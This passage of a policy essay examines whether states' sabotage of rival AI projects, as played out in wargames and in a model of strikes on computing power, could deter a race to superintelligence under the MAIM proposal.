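If deterrence had worked in a session, the leading team would have held back and nobody would have needed to attack it, so there would have been no halt to observe. Frequent sabotage therefore suggests that deterrence failed in Abecassis's games, whatever the attacks achieved. This may be a better argument against MAIM than the one he makes, though it applies mainly to the unmanaged version. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on escalation ladders, discuss red lines and verify each other's work, and they contrast this with a default of "unstructured preemption". Teams that attack each other as opportunities arise are an example of that default.

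### Whether the rulings resemble real attacks

The second premise depends largely on whether a developer can recover from an attack. An attack that destroys half a project stops it if the developer can't rebuild, but otherwise only delays it. Neither game has a published rule for recovery, so whoever ran the session decided whether a project could recover.

The designers' assumptions probably pushed those answers toward delay. In both games, AI progress is the default, so a facilitator who has to improvise the effect of a cyberattack will find it natural to delay that progress by some months and continue the game.

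Facilitators also have a reason to keep every team in the game. If a facilitator rules in the first hour that China's project is beyond repair, several players have little to do for the rest of the afternoon. This is a guess about incentives, and it has limits, since the rules of Intelligence Rising do let a session end early. But an early ending stops the game for everyone, whereas ending one project would leave that team idle while the others kept playing.

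Other features of the games, though, may overstate the threat from sabotage. Players face no real consequences when they order a strike, so projects in a game may face more attacks than real ones would. A real intelligence service might also pick the wrong datacenter, or never learn whether its malware had worked. If projects survived even under these conditions, Abecassis's case is somewhat stronger than the reported outcome alone suggests.

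The study of 43 games can't settle which bias is larger, because it relies on its facilitators' judgements and doesn't count how many attacks succeeded. A direct test would run the same scenario several times with different rules for damage and recovery, to see whether projects still survived when rebuilding was hard. Without such a test, the claim that sabotage slows projects without stopping them could reflect either what happened in play or what the facilitators already assumed.

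### When a delay is enough to deter

The third premise would matter even if the games were perfect simulations. Whether a delay hurts the leader depends on what happens to everyone else in the meantime. Take a country that expects to build superintelligence in 24 months and a rival that expects to need 30:

| Sabotage | Leader finishes | Rival finishes | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 30 | Leader, by 6 months |
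| 12-month delay to the leader only | Month 36 | Month 30 | Rival, by 6 months |
| 12-month delay to both | Month 36 | Month 42 | Leader, by 6 months |

In the second row, sabotage doesn't stop any project, but it turns a winning position into a losing one. In the third row, it delays both countries by a year without changing who wins. Abecassis reports that both sides in the games lost speed, which sounds more like the third row, but he doesn't say whether they lost equal amounts. An attacker that is six months behind catches up if the leader is delayed six months more than the attacker is.

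Whether the leader would then hold back depends on how much it values the alternative to racing. Suppose, for illustration, that its government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0, and a secure balance in which nobody races at 60. With a 70% chance of winning, racing is worth 70, so the government races. If the prospect of sabotage cuts that chance to 50%, holding back becomes the better choice, even though no attack would end the project. But suppose the government expects its rival to cheat, so that holding back is worth only 10. Sabotage would then have to cut the leader's chance of winning below 10%, which is close to the guaranteed failure that Abecassis thinks denial must threaten.

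High stakes alone therefore don't make the third premise true; holding back must also look nearly as bad as losing. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis gives reasons to expect that it would. He thinks neither the United States nor China is likely to accept potential inferiority, and that governments may let private companies continue because they fear any intervention would spoil their chances. He may be right, but his argument is about distrust between two governments, and the games' finding about delay is not evidence for or against it.

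Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise an objection that would apply even if sabotage worked perfectly. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state loses essentially as much by halting its own AI development as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. MAIM's defenders can answer that the threat should apply only to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A state that avoided those methods would keep the rest of its AI work, which it would risk losing if it used them. This answer works only if the attacker can tell from outside which methods the rival is using.

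#### The reply to Abecassis

Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to Abecassis by name. They say that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. In their example, a rival pursues superintelligence at any cost, and other states respond with gradually harsher sabotage, which would show how alarmed they were and how much further they might go. The rival would have to divert money and effort from research to protecting its project, even if nobody carried out the worst threats. If it still refused to negotiate, the other states would have good evidence of hostile intent and could consider "sober next steps".

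They do not expect matters to go that far, because they doubt a state that foresaw this response would make the attempt. MAIM is also meant to hold off destabilizing projects only "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. By that standard, sabotage in the games succeeded if it slowed projects by several years rather than several weeks, but Abecassis does not say how long the slowdowns lasted.

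This is a reasonable defense of the policy, but it weakens the case that the policy works by denial. In this defense, sabotage serves to signal, raise the rival's costs and gain time, while the unspecified next step ultimately restrains a determined rival. If that step is a wider attack, the policy relies on the threat of punishment, as Abecassis had argued it would have to.

The protective measures that Hendrycks and Khoja count as a burden on the rival would also make later sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a state that wanted to uphold deterrence could only threaten to use missiles, at the risk of nuclear escalation.

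#### Three steps and a six-month threshold

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate from December 2025, breaks the prediction in MAIM into three steps and puts a rough probability on each. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, while noting that the logic applies to other pairs of rivals:

1. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
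2. If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both of those hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, but treating the steps separately is useful because it distinguishes what an attack achieves from how the victim responds. If Chinese sabotage delays an American company by eight months in a game and the company carries on, the second step succeeds but the third fails.

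Delaney also describes the 25% more loosely, as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. By that definition, the same game counts as MAIM occurring. He considers separately whether the arrangement would last for years or some country would secretly break out of it, and he thinks this depends mostly on verification. One game can therefore support the claim that states will sabotage each other with some effect, and still count against the hope that this will produce stable restraint.

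Some of the counterpoints Delaney collects concern what the games may have missed. One is that an attacker could plant malicious code in a training run, or just claim to have. The project would finish on time, but its owner might not dare to use the model for military purposes. A facilitator who tracks only how fast each side advances would record this as a failed attack or no attack.

Delaney also expects that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI work in return for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for Washington to give way. If China attacked while racing ahead itself, he thinks the United States would be more likely to escalate. Abecassis describes this second situation, in which both countries sabotage each other and keep racing. If Delaney is right, the games tested the form of MAIM that is least likely to make either country back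 down.

He also gives reasons for doubt. The United States might keep going by moving its work into hardened underground datacenters or spreading it across many sites. This defense would be slow and expensive, which could give China time to catch up, and most computing power is now in a few places. So whether sabotage amounts to denial may depend on when it starts.

### The argument without the games

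Abecassis's first technical argument concerns interference in training. Developers measure a model's performance closely while they train it, so they would plausibly notice a problem long before training ended. They could then resume from the last good saved version. They would lose the work done since that version, plus the time they took to notice the problem.

The argument is convincing for one attack and less so for a sustained campaign. If a training run needs 100 days of good work and each attack ruins 10 days of it, an attack every 20 days would double the run to 200 days, and an attack every 10 days would keep it from ever finishing. Sabotage could therefore stop a project in principle, but only if the attacks ruin work as fast as the developer does it. That pace is hard to keep up, because a developer who discovers an intrusion usually closes the security hole that allowed it.

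Abecassis next argues that attacks meant to damage hardware would probably not reach enough of it. He estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware would be a harder target in some ways, since it can be spread across many sites, designs and operators. Someone would probably notice a cyberattack and contain it, if only by switching off the power, before it reached most of the machines. Abecassis thinks missiles and drones would have similar trouble reaching enough of the hardware, and it is unclear whether a government would dare to use them openly.

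He stresses that the important hardware is dispersed, while MAIM's proponents stress its concentration in a few enormous datacenters. Both descriptions could be right at different times. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training will at some point make large datacenters unnecessary for going beyond the current frontier, and that it is hard to see how MAIM would stop such advances.

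#### A model of strikes on computing power

A model of physical strikes quantifies part of the dispute. It starts from forecasts of how much computing power the United States and China will have and how quickly research will make AI software more efficient. It then removes part of a country's computing power and calculates how much later that country can train an AI model of a given capability. The modeller varied the share destroyed, whether the attacker also hit chip production, and whether the attacks continued.

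Strikes on existing datacenters had little effect, even when they destroyed 90% of a country's computing power, because the country was adding so much capacity each year that it soon made up the loss. Attacks on chip production caused a peak delay almost ten times as long, but they worked best early, when governments would have the least evidence that superintelligence was near. Later, most of the chips a project needed were already in place. Repeated attacks on new capacity slowed development much more than a single wave.

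The modeller suggests treating strikes as a delay of roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, which is when a state following MAIM would be most likely to strike.

The victim could also recover much of the lost time. In one variant, the government seized 90% of the country's surviving computing power, along with 90% of any built later, and gave it to the leading company to use only for AI research. This nearly cancelled the effect of a combined strike on datacenters and chip production. After some weaker attacks, the leading company ended up with more computing power than it would have had without an attack, because the strike prompted a consolidation that might not otherwise have happened.

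These results are consistent with Abecassis's claim about delay, but a year or more is a long time in a close race. If only the leading country were delayed that long, it would lose a six-month lead, as in the example above. The model also suggests that China's threat would be weaker than America's. A Chinese strike would have to hit many more sites, with armed forces less able to reach them, and the damage to chip supplies would also hurt China's own AI projects.

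The model assumes that the attacked country keeps racing and pays whatever it takes to rebuild. It can therefore be used to estimate how long rebuilding would take, but it can't be used to predict whether a government would rebuild or negotiate. The modeller notes that strikes would probably scare off private investors, so the real delay could be longer unless the state provided funding.

The model isn't fully independent of the games either. It takes its capability milestones and its account of software progress from the AI Futures Project, which also runs the AI 2027 exercise. If that group overestimates how fast AI research can speed itself up, both the model and the exercise will make projects look too resilient. Abecassis also gave the modeller feedback.

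The model covers only the physical destruction of computing power, not cyberattacks, the loss of researchers or economic pressure. The modeller acknowledges that measures short of missile strikes might still deter. There is no comparable estimate for covert sabotage, which Abecassis saw most often in the games.
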